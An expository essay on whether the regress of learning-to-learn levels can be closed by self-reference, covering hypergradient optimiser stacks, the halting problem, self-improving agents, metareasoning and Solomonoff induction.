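# Can a hierarchy of learning about learning be closed by a system that refers to itself?

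## Doing, learning, and learning to learn

Machine learning is the part of computer science that studies programs whose behaviour comes from data. A programmer can write a spam filter by hand, listing the words that mark a message as spam, or train one on messages that people have already sorted. To train it, the programmer runs a second program, the learning method, which adjusts the filter until its output matches the way people sorted the messages. People usually choose the learning method themselves. In metalearning, or "learning to learn", a program makes part of that choice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for any algorithm that learns at more than one level, with an inner loop that learns the task and an outer loop that improves the inner one. It adds that the levels sometimes interfere with each other and that learning then stops.

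An outer loop is a program that somebody has to design. According to *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), researchers who let a machine derive the learning algorithm usually end up designing the meta-learning algorithm instead. If a machine is to derive that algorithm too, it needs a further program, which also has to be designed, and so on. This is the regress of levels. Designers can stop it by fixing the top level by hand, or they can try to close the hierarchy by making some level serve as its own next level, so that no separate process stands above it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in his 1987 thesis, where learning strategies feed back onto themselves. Such a system is self-referential, meaning that it can read, represent or change a description of itself, including the part that does the changing.

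### Orders of intelligence

Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019) state the regress compactly in *k-th Order Intelligences*. Their classification rests on the difference between exploiting a model, which means using it to get answers, and exploring, which means looking for a model worth using. "Model" here covers anything a method takes for granted about its problem.

At order 1 there is only exploitation. A program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius always subtracts 32 and multiplies by 5/9. The formula would be useless without the assumption that a straight line relates the two scales, but the program doesn't represent that assumption separately, so its model is implicit.

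Suppose next that nobody has the formula, and an engineer has only paired readings from two thermometers. A program that fits a line to the readings returns a slope and an offset, which define a conversion formula, a method of order 1. Arjonilla and Kobayashi call this kind of task a learning problem and the program that handles it a meta-method, which is of order 2.

Their next step depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the agent includes both the converter and the fitting program, it learns, since its Celsius value for 70°F changes as readings come in. If it includes only the fitting program, the same machinery is doing an ordinary computation, a fixed procedure that turns a list of readings into two numbers. Redrawing the boundary has turned a learning problem into a computing problem one level up. Like every computing problem, it has an implicit model, in this case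 that the relation is a straight line and that the best line is the one with the smallest squared error. This is a meta-model, because it determines which models the learner can produce and how it searches among them. The construction relies on the resulting claim that exploring a model is exploiting a meta-model.

The same step can be repeated. If the true relation is curved, a program that fits only straight lines will still be wrong after more readings. A program that chooses a family of curves based on many past calibration jobs would be of order 3, and it too runs a fixed procedure with built-in assumptions. In symbols, M₁ turns inputs into outputs, M₂ turns data into an M₁, and Mₖ₊₁ turns experience with many problems into an Mₖ. For every k, drawing a boundary around Mₖ₊₁ makes it a computation with an implicit model, and a further process could search for a better model, so there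 is no last order.

The anthropologist Bateson (1972) described a similar ladder in an essay in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. He compared it with the physics of motion, where velocity is change of position and acceleration is change of velocity. Zero learning is a response that is not open to correction, whether it is right or wrong. Learning I corrects choices within a fixed set of alternatives. Learning II changes the way Learning I proceeds, for instance by revising the set. In reversal experiments, an animal learns to give one response to one signal and a different response to another, and then the experimenter repeatedly swaps the signals' meanings. Relearning after a single swap is Learning I. If the animal relearns in fewer trials after many swaps than it did after the first, it shows Learning II.

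Bateson's numbers are one lower than those of Arjonilla and Kobayashi, so his zero learning is their order 1. In *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication*, von Goldammer and Paul (2007) assigned chess computers to learning 0 and artificial neural networks to learning I, which fits. A chess computer is at the bottom because complexity does not raise the order. Bateson's own example is the ideal player of mathematical game theory, who performs every relevant calculation and may make random or exploratory moves when the calculation favours them. The player stays at zero because no outcome changes how he will calculate next time.

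Bateson also noticed something like the boundary move, and saw that it could reduce all learning to zero learning. Learning presupposes that the same context can recur. Someone who treats every moment as a new context can say that Pavlov's dog, which came to salivate at a buzzer, never learned anything, because its circuits held from the start one response to the buzzer and another to the buzzer after all those trials. A system therefore has an order only under a particular description, and counting orders makes sense only while the boundary and the recurring context stay fixed.

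Not every loop in a program adds an order. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) calls one loop "meta" to another if the first loop's results should make the second learn better. Take an agent that pulls the levers of slot machines with unknown payouts. Within an episode it learns which lever pays best, and over many episodes it learns how to find that lever quickly. These are two learning loops. A single pull may also run as a loop over several time steps in the code, but it acts only as one long time step and adds no "meta". *Nested Learning* (2025) instead assigns levels by how often each component changes, with the slowest at the highest level. The two methods often give the same count, since outer loops tend to be slow. But frequency alone would not separate the upper levels of the example that follows, where two numbers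 on different levels both change at every step.

### A step size for the step size

Suppose a program predicts y as w times x, where the weight w is a single adjustable number. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 3, half the squared error is ½(w − 3)², and its slope at w is g = w − 3. Using w to predict is order 1.

Gradient descent changes w by moving it against the slope:

new w = w − a·g

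The step size a determines how far the weight moves at each step. From w = 0 with a = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.3 and then 0.57, each step removing a tenth of the remaining error. With a = 1, it reaches 3 in one step. If a is above 2, the error grows at every step. Learning therefore depends heavily on a, but the rule does not set it.

Gradient descent can adjust a as well. Write h for the slope at the previous weight. The present w came from the previous weight by subtracting a·h, so a slightly larger a would have moved w by −h for each unit of increase, and the error by −g·h. Moving a against that slope, with a step size b of its own, gives

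new a = a + b·g·h

The step size a grows when two successive slopes have the same sign, because w is still heading the same way, and shrinks when the signs differ, because w has overshot. Somebody still has to set b. With b = 0.01, the second step uses a = 0.181 and takes w to 0.79, compared with 0.57 for the fixed step size. With b = 1, the second step uses a = 8.2 and takes w to 22.4.

| Order | In the example | Still set by hand | Bateson's term |
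|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w turns x into a prediction | w | Zero learning |
| 2 | gradient descent changes w | a | Learning I |
| 3 | gradient descent changes a | b | Learning II |
| 4 | gradient descent changes b | c, the step size for b | Learning III |

In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) built the table's fourth row and many more. They started from the rule for a above, an idea that Almeida and colleagues had published in 1999, and tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified 77.5% of test images correctly with a step size fixed at 0.01, and 88.4% when gradient descent adjusted the step size from that starting value. They then stacked optimisers into towers, up to fifty high in a test of running time, which grew only in proportion to the height. Taller towers depended less on the value at the top. Each extra level widened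 the range of workable starting values roughly tenfold, until the gain ran out after five or six levels. The range widened only downwards. Towers of every height failed with starting values above 100, probably because such large jumps leave too noisy an error to learn from. A person still has to choose the top value, and in the published code a tower ends by default in an optimiser that does nothing.

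Researchers have since developed some theory for order 3. In *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave the first rigorous convergence analysis of the 25-year-old method and explained the instability its users had reported. *High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation* (2025) describes a scheme for orders in general, which recursively promotes meta-learners to higher-order learners.

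### Making the top level its own next level

Arjonilla and Kobayashi regard the endless sequence as an obstacle to exploring meta-models, and they suggest ending it by equating order k with order k+1. The model at that order would be its own meta-model. The step-size example allows a crude case. Let a serve as its own step size, in place of b:

new a = a + a·g·h

This version has no b to set. From w = 0 and a = 0.1, the second step uses a = 0.91 and brings w to 2.76, closer to 3 than either earlier version came. When w starts at −97, starting a at 0.0001 brings w to exactly 3 at the second step, but starting a at 0.1 sends w past 80,000. The starting value of a still comes from outside, as do the form of the rule and the measure of error. The measure of error can be called an outer rule, meaning a test or objective that a self-modifying system does not itself change.

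Arjonilla and Kobayashi acknowledge that self-referential meta-models bring their own problems. Logic and the theory of computation suggest three possible difficulties: incompleteness, inconsistency and the P versus NP problem. Incompleteness means that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal theory leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Inconsistency is the danger that a system that describes itself will contradict itself. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether any of these prevents a closed hierarchy remains to be tested. Incompleteness most directly affects a learner that changes itself only after proving the change good, and the rule for a above doesn't rely on proofs. P versus NP concerns running time, so it might make the search for a better method slow without ruling out a closed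 hierarchy.

Inconsistency looks like the most immediate of the three. Bateson based his hierarchy on Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which forbids a class from being a member of itself, and a model that is its own meta-model seems to break that rule. But Bateson also remarked that computers, unlike logic, operate in time. He wrote that a computer that runs into a paradox oscillates rather than vanishing.

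### Programs as data, and the halting problem

If the orders are functions, it is hard to see how two of them could be the same, because M₁ takes a temperature and M₂ takes a list of readings. Computer programs offer a way around this problem, because a program is also text that another program can take as input.

Alan Turing worked this out in 1936 for an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and an endless tape of symbols. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under its reading head determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Turing converted every such table into a string of letters and then into a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes his universal machine as having the rules of some other machine on one part of its tape and a record of that machine's successive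 configurations on another. It finds the rule that matches the latest configuration, writes out the next one, and repeats. The rules and records are both strings of letters, so it compares, copies and erases them in the same way. One universal machine can therefore run methods of every order. A method of order 7 is the same sort of object as a method of order 1, and a program that edits texts could be given its own text to edit.

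A function is computable if some program always halts with its value. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A proof that a function is not computable therefore rules out every program, even one with unlimited time and memory.

The best-known proof of that kind concerns the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument. Suppose some program H always decides correctly. Then we can build a program q that takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts on its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever, and if H returns no, q halts. When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it does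 not halt, so H cannot exist.

This is a diagonal argument. A table lists every program down the side and every program's text along the top, with a yes or no in each cell for whether that program halts on that text. The program q reverses the entries on the diagonal, so its row would have to differ from every row in the table, including its own. Strachey (1965) published a version in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, using a routine of a few lines that loops if the supposed test classifies it as terminating. Turing had once told him a proof in a railway carriage, but Strachey had forgotten it. Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the phrase "halting problem" nor this proof, though it proves closely related problems undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu found the familiar argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the phrase in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

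The theorem rules out a single test that correctly determines whether each program halts, although one can still prove that a particular program halts. This matters for learning because a process of order 2 or above may generate candidate programs, and no general test can remove exactly those that would run forever.

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considered a weaker demand, in which a machine may change its answer any finite number of times and need not signal when its answer is final. A question is limit-computable if such a machine eventually settles on the right answer. The halting problem is limit-computable because a machine can print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if the program ever stops. The final answer is always correct, but an observer who sees "no" can never be sure that it is final. Putnam proved that the limit-computable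 questions are exactly those that a computer could decide if it could look up answers to the halting problem.

Gold's *Limiting recursion*, published in the same journal issue as Putnam's paper, treats the idea as an endless series of guesses that are all correct and identical from some point on. Gold took this as a model of inductive thought, and much learning from data resembles it, since a learner can reach the right rule without being able to tell that it has. Schubert (1974) suggested that limits of limits might count as higher-order inductive inference, carried out by an ever-growing community of lower-order machines working together. This gives a hierarchy of exactly defined orders of learning.

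A fixed point of a function f is an input that f returns unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Halving a number has the fixed point 0, but adding one has no fixed point. Swapping yes and no has none either, which also explains why H fails, since its answer about q would have to equal its own opposite. The proposal to equate order k with order k+1 also requires a fixed point. Let F assign to each method a method one order up that produces it. A model that is its own meta-model is then an M for which F(M) = M. Such an M need not be a learner, since a program that ignores all data and prints its own text would satisfy the equation and learn nothing.

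## Whether the levels must continue, and what another level adds

A fixed point is worth looking for only if the series of levels would otherwise have no end. The argument that it has none runs as follows:

1. Every learner has a method.
2. That method may be wrong for the problem at hand.
3. Correcting it takes another learner, one level up.
4. The learner one level up also has a method, which may be wrong too.

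If all four statements hold, no learner is the last, and a machine that learns without outside help seems to need infinitely many levels.

Every learner almost certainly has a method, since even a program that changed its settings at random would follow a rule for doing so. Whether that method could be wrong depends on the problems the learner will meet. If a straight-line formula relates every pair of thermometers, a program that fits straight lines never needs correcting, so its designer doesn't need to add another level. The worry that the method could be wrong applies to a learner that might face any problem. Universal prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis at once, is an attempt to cover even that case with a single method.

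The claim that correction requires another learner one level up is the weakest of the four. A person can correct a program once and then leave. A method can also include its own correction, like the step size that served as its own step size. Or a program can hold ten methods, test each on past data and use the one with the smallest error. In Arjonilla and Kobayashi's scheme, that comparison counts as a higher order, but it is a fixed rule of a few lines, and nothing has to run above it.

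According to the final statement, every level may benefit from a better one above it. It does not follow that a level cannot work until the one above exists. Similarly, we can count to ten even though every whole number has a larger one.

### Improvement, operation and justification

The regress seems compelling partly because three claims about the levels are easily confused. One is that every level can be improved. This is usually true and harmless. Gradient descent with a hand-chosen step size still reduces the error, even if another step size would reduce it faster.

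Working systems contradict the much stronger claim that every level needs a running process above it. A stack of optimisers ends in one that does nothing, yet the network at the bottom still learns. If the claim were true, the lowest level could not take a step until the level above had taken one, that level would have to wait for the next, and so on without end, so the machine could never start.

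The remaining claim is that every level needs a justification from above, meaning a reason to trust what it does. A machine can run without one. A temperature converter can give correct answers even if no one has shown that they are correct, although its user may be unsure of them. The need for justification is harder to dismiss than the need for a running process, and logicians have tried to provide justification level by level, as in Turing's series of ever stronger logics.

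### Why one program can do the work of many levels

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that adding levels beyond one where a machine can stop does not let it solve problems it otherwise could not, at least for questions with a definite yes or no answer.

Lu treats everything about an agent that can change as one finite string of symbols. The string contains the program that answers questions, its stored data, its training code, the test that evaluates proposed changes, and the improver that proposes them. A computable rule turns each string into the next. The improver may rewrite the test, itself, or the interpreter that runs all the other code. A single ordinary program can still simulate the whole process by starting with the first string and applying the rule repeatedly until an answer appears. If the agent eventually gives the right answer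 to every question of some kind, that program does too.

This is Turing's universal machine applied to an agent that changes itself. The proof holds for any number of revisions, even if the agent chooses how many levels to use for each question. So no such agent can decide the halting problem, however many levels it builds.

The theorem also requires the choice of program to be computable. For any single yes-or-no question, either the trivial program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is right. An agent that always picked the right one could decide any such question, but it would already need the answers in order to pick. Even if the agent can consult an outside source, it is no stronger than a single program that can consult the same source. A fixed, finite set of training data adds no power, because a programmer could have written the data into the program from the start.

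Repeated limits behave differently. A single limit already settles the halting problem, and putting one limit inside another gives still more. Take the question of whether a program p halts on every input, which a single limit cannot settle. Define

g(p, s, t) = 1 if p halts on every input from 0 to s within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

Any computer can work out g. If s is held fixed while t grows, the value of g eventually stops changing and shows whether p halts on all inputs up to s. As s then grows, these final values also stop changing, and the value they reach shows whether p halts on every input. Lu sets out the general pattern, which follows from classical results. With k nested limits, one can answer exactly the questions that a computer could decide if it could look up answers to the k-th in a series of halting problems. The series starts with the ordinary halting problem, and each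 later one is about programs that can look up answers to the one before.

This is a true hierarchy, in which each additional limit makes new questions answerable. A level in a working program runs for a finite time and returns a result, whereas a limit depends on an endless sequence of guesses. A limit's extra power disappears if a computable rule can determine when to stop. If a program could always compute a stage at which the current guess was right, an ordinary computation could run the guesses up to that stage and print the answer.

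### Knowing when learning is complete

The question of when to stop raises the claim about justification again. Lu studies this question with a learner that queries a teacher for correct answers and must determine when it can do without the teacher.

Suppose each question is a number and the answer depends only on its last three binary digits. The rule picks some, all or none of those digits and answers 1 if an odd number of the picked digits are 1s, so there are eight possible rules. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules still fit, one using the two lowest digits and the other using only the third, and they disagree about the number 1. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, only one rule would have remained, and the learner could have stopped asking the teacher, with a guarantee that it would answer correctly for every number.

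The guarantee depends on knowing beforehand that only those eight rules are possible. No program can supply such knowledge for arbitrary candidates. Suppose one candidate program always answers 0, while another receives a number t and answers 1 if some chosen program e has halted within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If a method could produce, for any two candidates, a finite list of test questions that was sure to expose any difference between them, running the second candidate on its list would reveal whether e ever halts, which no program can determine for every e. So no such method exists. The difficulty comes from pairs that might be identical, since a plain search will find a question that separates two candidates if they are known to differ.

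A learner can often dismiss its teacher without being certain that it has learned the rule. In Lu's simulations, one learner dismissed the teacher once a statistical check showed that its error rate was very probably below 2%. When 99% of the questions came from a restricted set, this learner dismissed the teacher in 91% of trials, and its error never exceeded the target. Another learner waited until the questions it happened to receive had completely determined the rule, which happened in 5% of trials. The statistical check required far more answers from the teacher, averaging about 950 per trial against 47 for the learner that waited.

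### Less tuning by hand

Extra levels do not widen the range of answerable questions, so their value must lie in speed, in saving data or in reducing people's work. Lu's simplest example is an agent that keeps a table of answers it has already worked out. The number of questions it can answer quickly can grow forever, without the agent deciding anything that its original program could not.

Stacking optimisers reduces the need to tune settings by hand. In the 2022 version of their work, Chandra and colleagues went beyond handwritten digits to larger networks and other kinds of data. In one test, they trained a network to predict the next character in a text by Tolstoy. They compared Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, with Adam under one more level that adjusted its settings. The table gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain the network remains about the next character, so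 lower is better.

| Starting step size | Adam alone | Adam with one more level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (too low) | 8.71 ± 0.91 | 6.51 ± 0.88 |
| 0.002 (an expert's choice) | 5.27 ± 0.31 | 5.41 ± 0.26 |
| 0.01 (too high) | 5.77 ± 0.34 | 5.45 ± 0.76 |

The extra level made up much of the loss from a starting value that was too low. It brought no improvement when an expert had already chosen the value well, and the gain at the high value was smaller than the spread between runs. In a test with a large image network, a starting step size of one millionth left 91.5% of test images misclassified. Adding a level reduced that to 11%. For another image network, experts had designed a schedule that cut the step size by a factor of ten at two set points in training. The added level found a similar schedule by itself and matched the final result.

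Taller stacks were even less sensitive to the starting value. With three levels, one design gave reasonable results on all the main tests for starting values that spanned several powers of ten, and each level added only 1–2% to the running time. But on networks larger than the digit recogniser, training broke down if the upper step sizes started too high. Chandra and colleagues therefore used one set of upper step sizes when the bottom one started low and a much smaller set when it started high, so the setup already included some information about which way the starting value was wrong. Like the earlier towers, the stacks failed when starting values were far too high.

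*Read the Signs* (2023) objects that earlier methods for reducing sensitivity to the step size added settings that also needed tuning, which "seems to defeat the purpose". The paper returns to Jacobs's 1988 rule, which gives each weight its own step size and adjusts it according to whether successive slopes have the same sign. The objection applies fully to a single added level, which replaces one number that must be set with another. It applies less to a tall stack, where the number at the top matters less, although the two sets of starting values show that it still matters.

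### Three loops in an evolved network

Stacked optimisers repeat one operation at every level. In the experiment in Thomas Miconi's *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, however, each loop learns something different and stores it in a different place.

A network of 70 artificial neurons receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. There are 16 possible rules for turning the two signals into an answer. The innermost loop is a single trial, in which the network holds the signals in the activity of its neurons. The middle loop is a lifetime of 400 trials under one rule. After each answer, a reward signal changes the connections between neurons, so the network can learn the rule. The outermost loop is evolution over 1,000 generations of 500 networks each. It changes the connections a network starts with and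 how much each connection can change during a lifetime.

During evolution, Miconi withheld the rule of answering whether the two signals are the same, along with its opposite. Networks from the first generation learned little in a lifetime, but those from the last generation could learn the withheld rule within a lifetime from signals and rewards alone.

He then removed the loops one at a time. With the connections frozen during each lifetime, the networks learned neither the rules used in evolution nor an easier one that he had kept out. They failed even with twice as many neurons, although in theory a network with frozen connections could do the whole job by storing everything in its neurons' activity, much as one program can do the work of many levels. When Miconi let only the connections among ten neurons change, learning worked again, if less smoothly. That network had about as much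 storage capacity as the doubled one with frozen connections, so extra memory does not account for the difference. He also replaced evolution with a single lifetime of 1,000 tasks in a row, and performance on the missing rule stayed at chance.

This is good evidence that the division into loops can determine whether a small network learns at all. But the tasks are very simple, and Miconi grants that they arguably involve learning to memorise more than learning to learn. The top level of his hierarchy is also fixed. Evolution runs for a set number of generations, and the Adam optimiser turns its results into updates at a constant learning rate of 0.003.

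A further level can also do worse than a better design one level down. Lu tested this with learners that each followed a list of questions to ask a teacher. One learner kept its original list, and another revised its list between tasks. Halfway through, the most common kinds of question changed. Lu then measured how much of the likely material each learner could answer with certainty while still learning. The average was 9% for the fixed list and 50% for the revised one. A simple rule that always chose the question that would settle the most of the current sample reached 53% and examined about one sixty-fifth as many samples.

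### Deciding how to decide

The same regress arises in the economic theory of choice. In standard models, people choose the best available action. Since finding it can take a lot of thought, some models instead have people choose the best procedure for deciding, taking into account the effort of thinking. But someone who cannot find the best action may be no better at finding the best procedure, and choosing a procedure for choosing procedures raises the same difficulty. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, looks for a point where the regress stops.

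His example is a choice between $100 and the value of a complicated formula. Suppose the formula gives nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The rule fully determines the prize, but a person who knows the rule may have no idea which option is better. He could guess or try to work it out. If he doesn't know how long each of the several methods would take, he might first buy a book of algorithms, but then he has to choose which book to buy.

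Lipman starts with the set of actions and adds every procedure that computes something about the actions before choosing one. The person choosing may be unsure about these procedures too, so Lipman adds procedures for investigating them, and so on. At a fixed point, the options would already include every available way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them, so a further level would add nothing.

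Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on generally does not reach such a set. Consider a procedure that investigates something new at level 1, then at level 2, and so on without end. No numbered level contains the whole procedure, even though each step belongs to one. Lipman therefore adds another level after all the numbered ones and continues from there. A sequence that continues past infinity like this is called transfinite, and he proves that a long enough one reaches a fixed point.

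The proof needs a cap, which may be infinite, on how many levels a single computation can draw information from. The cap ensures that some stage is too far along for any one procedure to reach from below, and no new options appear at that stage. Without it, each stage would produce more possible computations than the description of the person's uncertainty could cover, and the set of computations would grow forever. The ordinary numbered levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results, every procedure has a maximum number of steps, and the cap is finite.

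Once the set is complete, the person takes whichever option looks best to him. He may be badly mistaken, but the set already includes every way of checking. Lipman concludes that economists can assume people choose procedures optimally without contradicting the idea that rationality is limited.

This closes the hierarchy in a description of a person but does not give a method that a machine could run. Lipman says explicitly that the economist goes through the infinite sequence and the person does not. His proof shows that a complete set exists but not how to construct one, and it takes the person's initial perceptions as given. Everything else depends on those perceptions and nothing in the model sets them, as with the number at the top of a stack of optimisers. Some uncertainty also remains at the fixed point, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

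### The time each level takes

In Lipman's model, the value of each procedure reflects the resources that thinking uses, but the final choice among all the procedures uses none. A real machine needs time for that choice too. Artificial intelligence researchers call this choice metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason and about what.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. A longer calculation gives a better plan, but the storm gets closer while the rover calculates. Lin treats the decision between thinking and acting as a planning problem of its own. Solving it takes at most polynomially longer than solving the original problem, but still appreciably longer, and setting it up may require finding the original problem's plan first. The rover would then have to decide how to divide its time between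 planning and metareasoning, which is another problem one level up. Lin notes that this leads to an endless series of problems, each requiring more computation than the last.

Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even one such level can be hard. In their example, a newspaper company has a few hours of computing time each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much any amount of that time would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company cannot build a good allocation by adding one hour at a time.

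Conitzer and Sandholm prove that problems of this kind are NP-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all of them quickly. A fast method would exist if every extra hour on a city saved less than the hour before, but real algorithms often break that pattern, for instance because they need time to set up before they improve anything. The problem can be even harder when an agent must also decide which uncertain facts to investigate.

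The time objection is therefore a stronger argument against a tall hierarchy than the original regress is. A machine can always stop at some level, but each level it keeps uses time that the levels below could have used. The amount of time varies widely. Another level added only 1–2% to the running time of a stack of optimisers, because it reused slopes that the network had to compute anyway. In planning, the level above can take more time than the work it is supposed to save. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) treats the division of time as a mathematical problem and notes that the best share for metareasoning is sometimes little or nothing.

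Lin ends the series with a simplifying assumption. At each step, the agent estimates how much one more round of thinking would improve its plan, assuming it will never think again afterwards. This assumption is usually false, and it can make the agent overlook gains that need several rounds. But the estimate is quick, and the agent makes a new one at every step, so it can still decide to think later. In simulated tests, the method did best on problems where choosing the right time to think could help most.

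## A universal learner as the top level

A higher level is worth adding only if it can supply something the learner below it lacks. A learner that already held every possible hypothesis, including every learning method, would need no higher level. Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964. It would close the hierarchy without referring to itself, because it never has to change its own method.

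Solomonoff held that every problem of learning from data amounts to predicting how a long sequence of symbols continues. If the sequence records thermometer readings as 0s and 1s, for example, the learner gives a probability for the next bit.

### A prior over all programs

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner starts with, before any data. To define Solomonoff's prior, take a universal machine U that reads a program one bit at a time and prints bits as it goes, and feed it coin flips. The prior, M, gives each string x the probability that U's output begins with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so, as Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes it,

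M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that make U print x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and each p ends at the last bit that U must read to print x. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 appended.

Suppose only two programs print 0101. One has 5 bits and alternates forever, and the other has 9 bits and prints only 1s from then on. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17. If it is 1, the shorter program is ruled out. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs print any string, but each long one has very little weight.

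Suppose that some program of ℓ bits prints the whole true sequence. That program never drops out, so M's probability for the observed string never falls below 2^(−ℓ). This probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each bit in turn. It starts at 1 and falls by at least half whenever M gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most ℓ times. If the program has 100 bits, M makes at most 100 such errors in an infinite sequence.

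Hutter's version of the bound adds up how far each probability falls short of 1:

sum over all t of (1 − M's probability for the actual bit t) ≤ ℓ · ln 2

A similar bound holds when a computable random process produces the data. It limits the expected total distance between M's probabilities and the true ones, where ℓ is now the length of the shortest program for the process.

These bounds do not indicate when the errors will occur. In one of Hutter's examples, the data repeat a single image that takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors then allows up to a million, which makes it useless here. A second bound, on future errors, shows that M makes only a few more after receiving the first image.

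### Learning methods as hypotheses

A learning method that gives a probability for each next bit also gives every string a probability, the product of its predictions, so it is a hypothesis like any other. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses this correspondence to treat a weighted mixture of hypotheses as a mixture of competing predictors. A predictor's loss on a bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave that bit. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with starting weight w by at most −log₂ w, on every sequence and at every length. For a starting weight of 1/8, the excess is at most 3 bits. If a program that fits curves predicts thermometer readings better than one that fits straight lines, the mixture soon does almost as well as the curve fitter, without an added process of order 3 to choose between them.

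M also contains hypotheses about hypotheses, encoded as program prefixes. U is universal, so it can run any other machine T after reading a code for T. Some patterns may have shorter programs on T than on U. For instance, T might read its input as the coefficients of a curve, so that smooth series of readings have short programs. The prefix that turns U into T is a guess about which patterns are likely, so it belongs one level up in the scheme of orders. If the prefix is 12 bits long, every pattern needs at most 12 more bits on U than on T, and M's total loss exceeds that of T's own prior by at most 12 bits. If T is also universal, a second prefix can follow the first, and so on to any depth. All these levels are part of the single distribution M, and one rule updates them.

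Young (2026) tried adding a level explicitly in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. A language model learns from many separate texts, and joining them into one long string could add patterns that none of the texts contain, such as the order someone sorted them in. Young therefore puts a probability on each universal machine and updates it after each text. Suppose machines A and B start out equally likely. If the first text has probability 1/8 under A's prior and 1/32 under B's, A's share is 80% when the second text begins.

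Averaging the Solomonoff priors of two universal machines gives another weighted mixture of the same hypotheses. Young proves that the mixtures of Solomonoff priors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the Solomonoff priors. Adding a level that averages over these priors therefore gives no new prior for a single sequence.

Somebody outside the system still has to choose the universal machine U, just as somebody has to pick the number at the top of a stack of optimisers. Switching to another universal machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, but the constant can be large, and Young notes that a bad enough choice makes the error bound as large as one likes. The choice matters less as data accumulate, but Hutter grants that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, and recommends putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data.

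### Putnam's diagonal argument

No program can do what M does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's project of finding a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam required that such a formula eventually detect every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short proof that no method can do both:

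1. Take any computable predictor.
2. Compute the probability it gives to a 1 as the first bit. Write 0 if that probability is above 1/2, and otherwise write 1.
3. Give the predictor the bits written so far, compute its probability that the next is 1, and choose the next bit in the same way.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because the predictor is. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2.

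Laplace's rule, a simple way to predict from frequencies, illustrates this. After n bits, of which n₁ were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
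| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence just alternates, but Laplace's rule never learns it, because it counts the bits and ignores their order.

A better program keeps separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. It soon learns that 1 and 0 alternate. Putnam's construction then produces a different sequence, 110110011001…, in which 1100 repeats after the first three bits. A program that keeps separate counts for each pair of preceding bits would learn that sequence too, but the construction would produce another that it fails to predict.

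Any computable predictor can be repaired by adding its failing sequence to its hypotheses and giving that sequence some weight. The new predictor learns the sequence, but it is still computable, so it has a failing sequence of its own. The hierarchy therefore returns among computable learners, since each has another above it that succeeds where it failed. Automating the repairs does not help, because a program that repairs itself forever by a computable rule amounts to one program, as with Lu's self-revising agents, and Putnam's construction applies to that program too.

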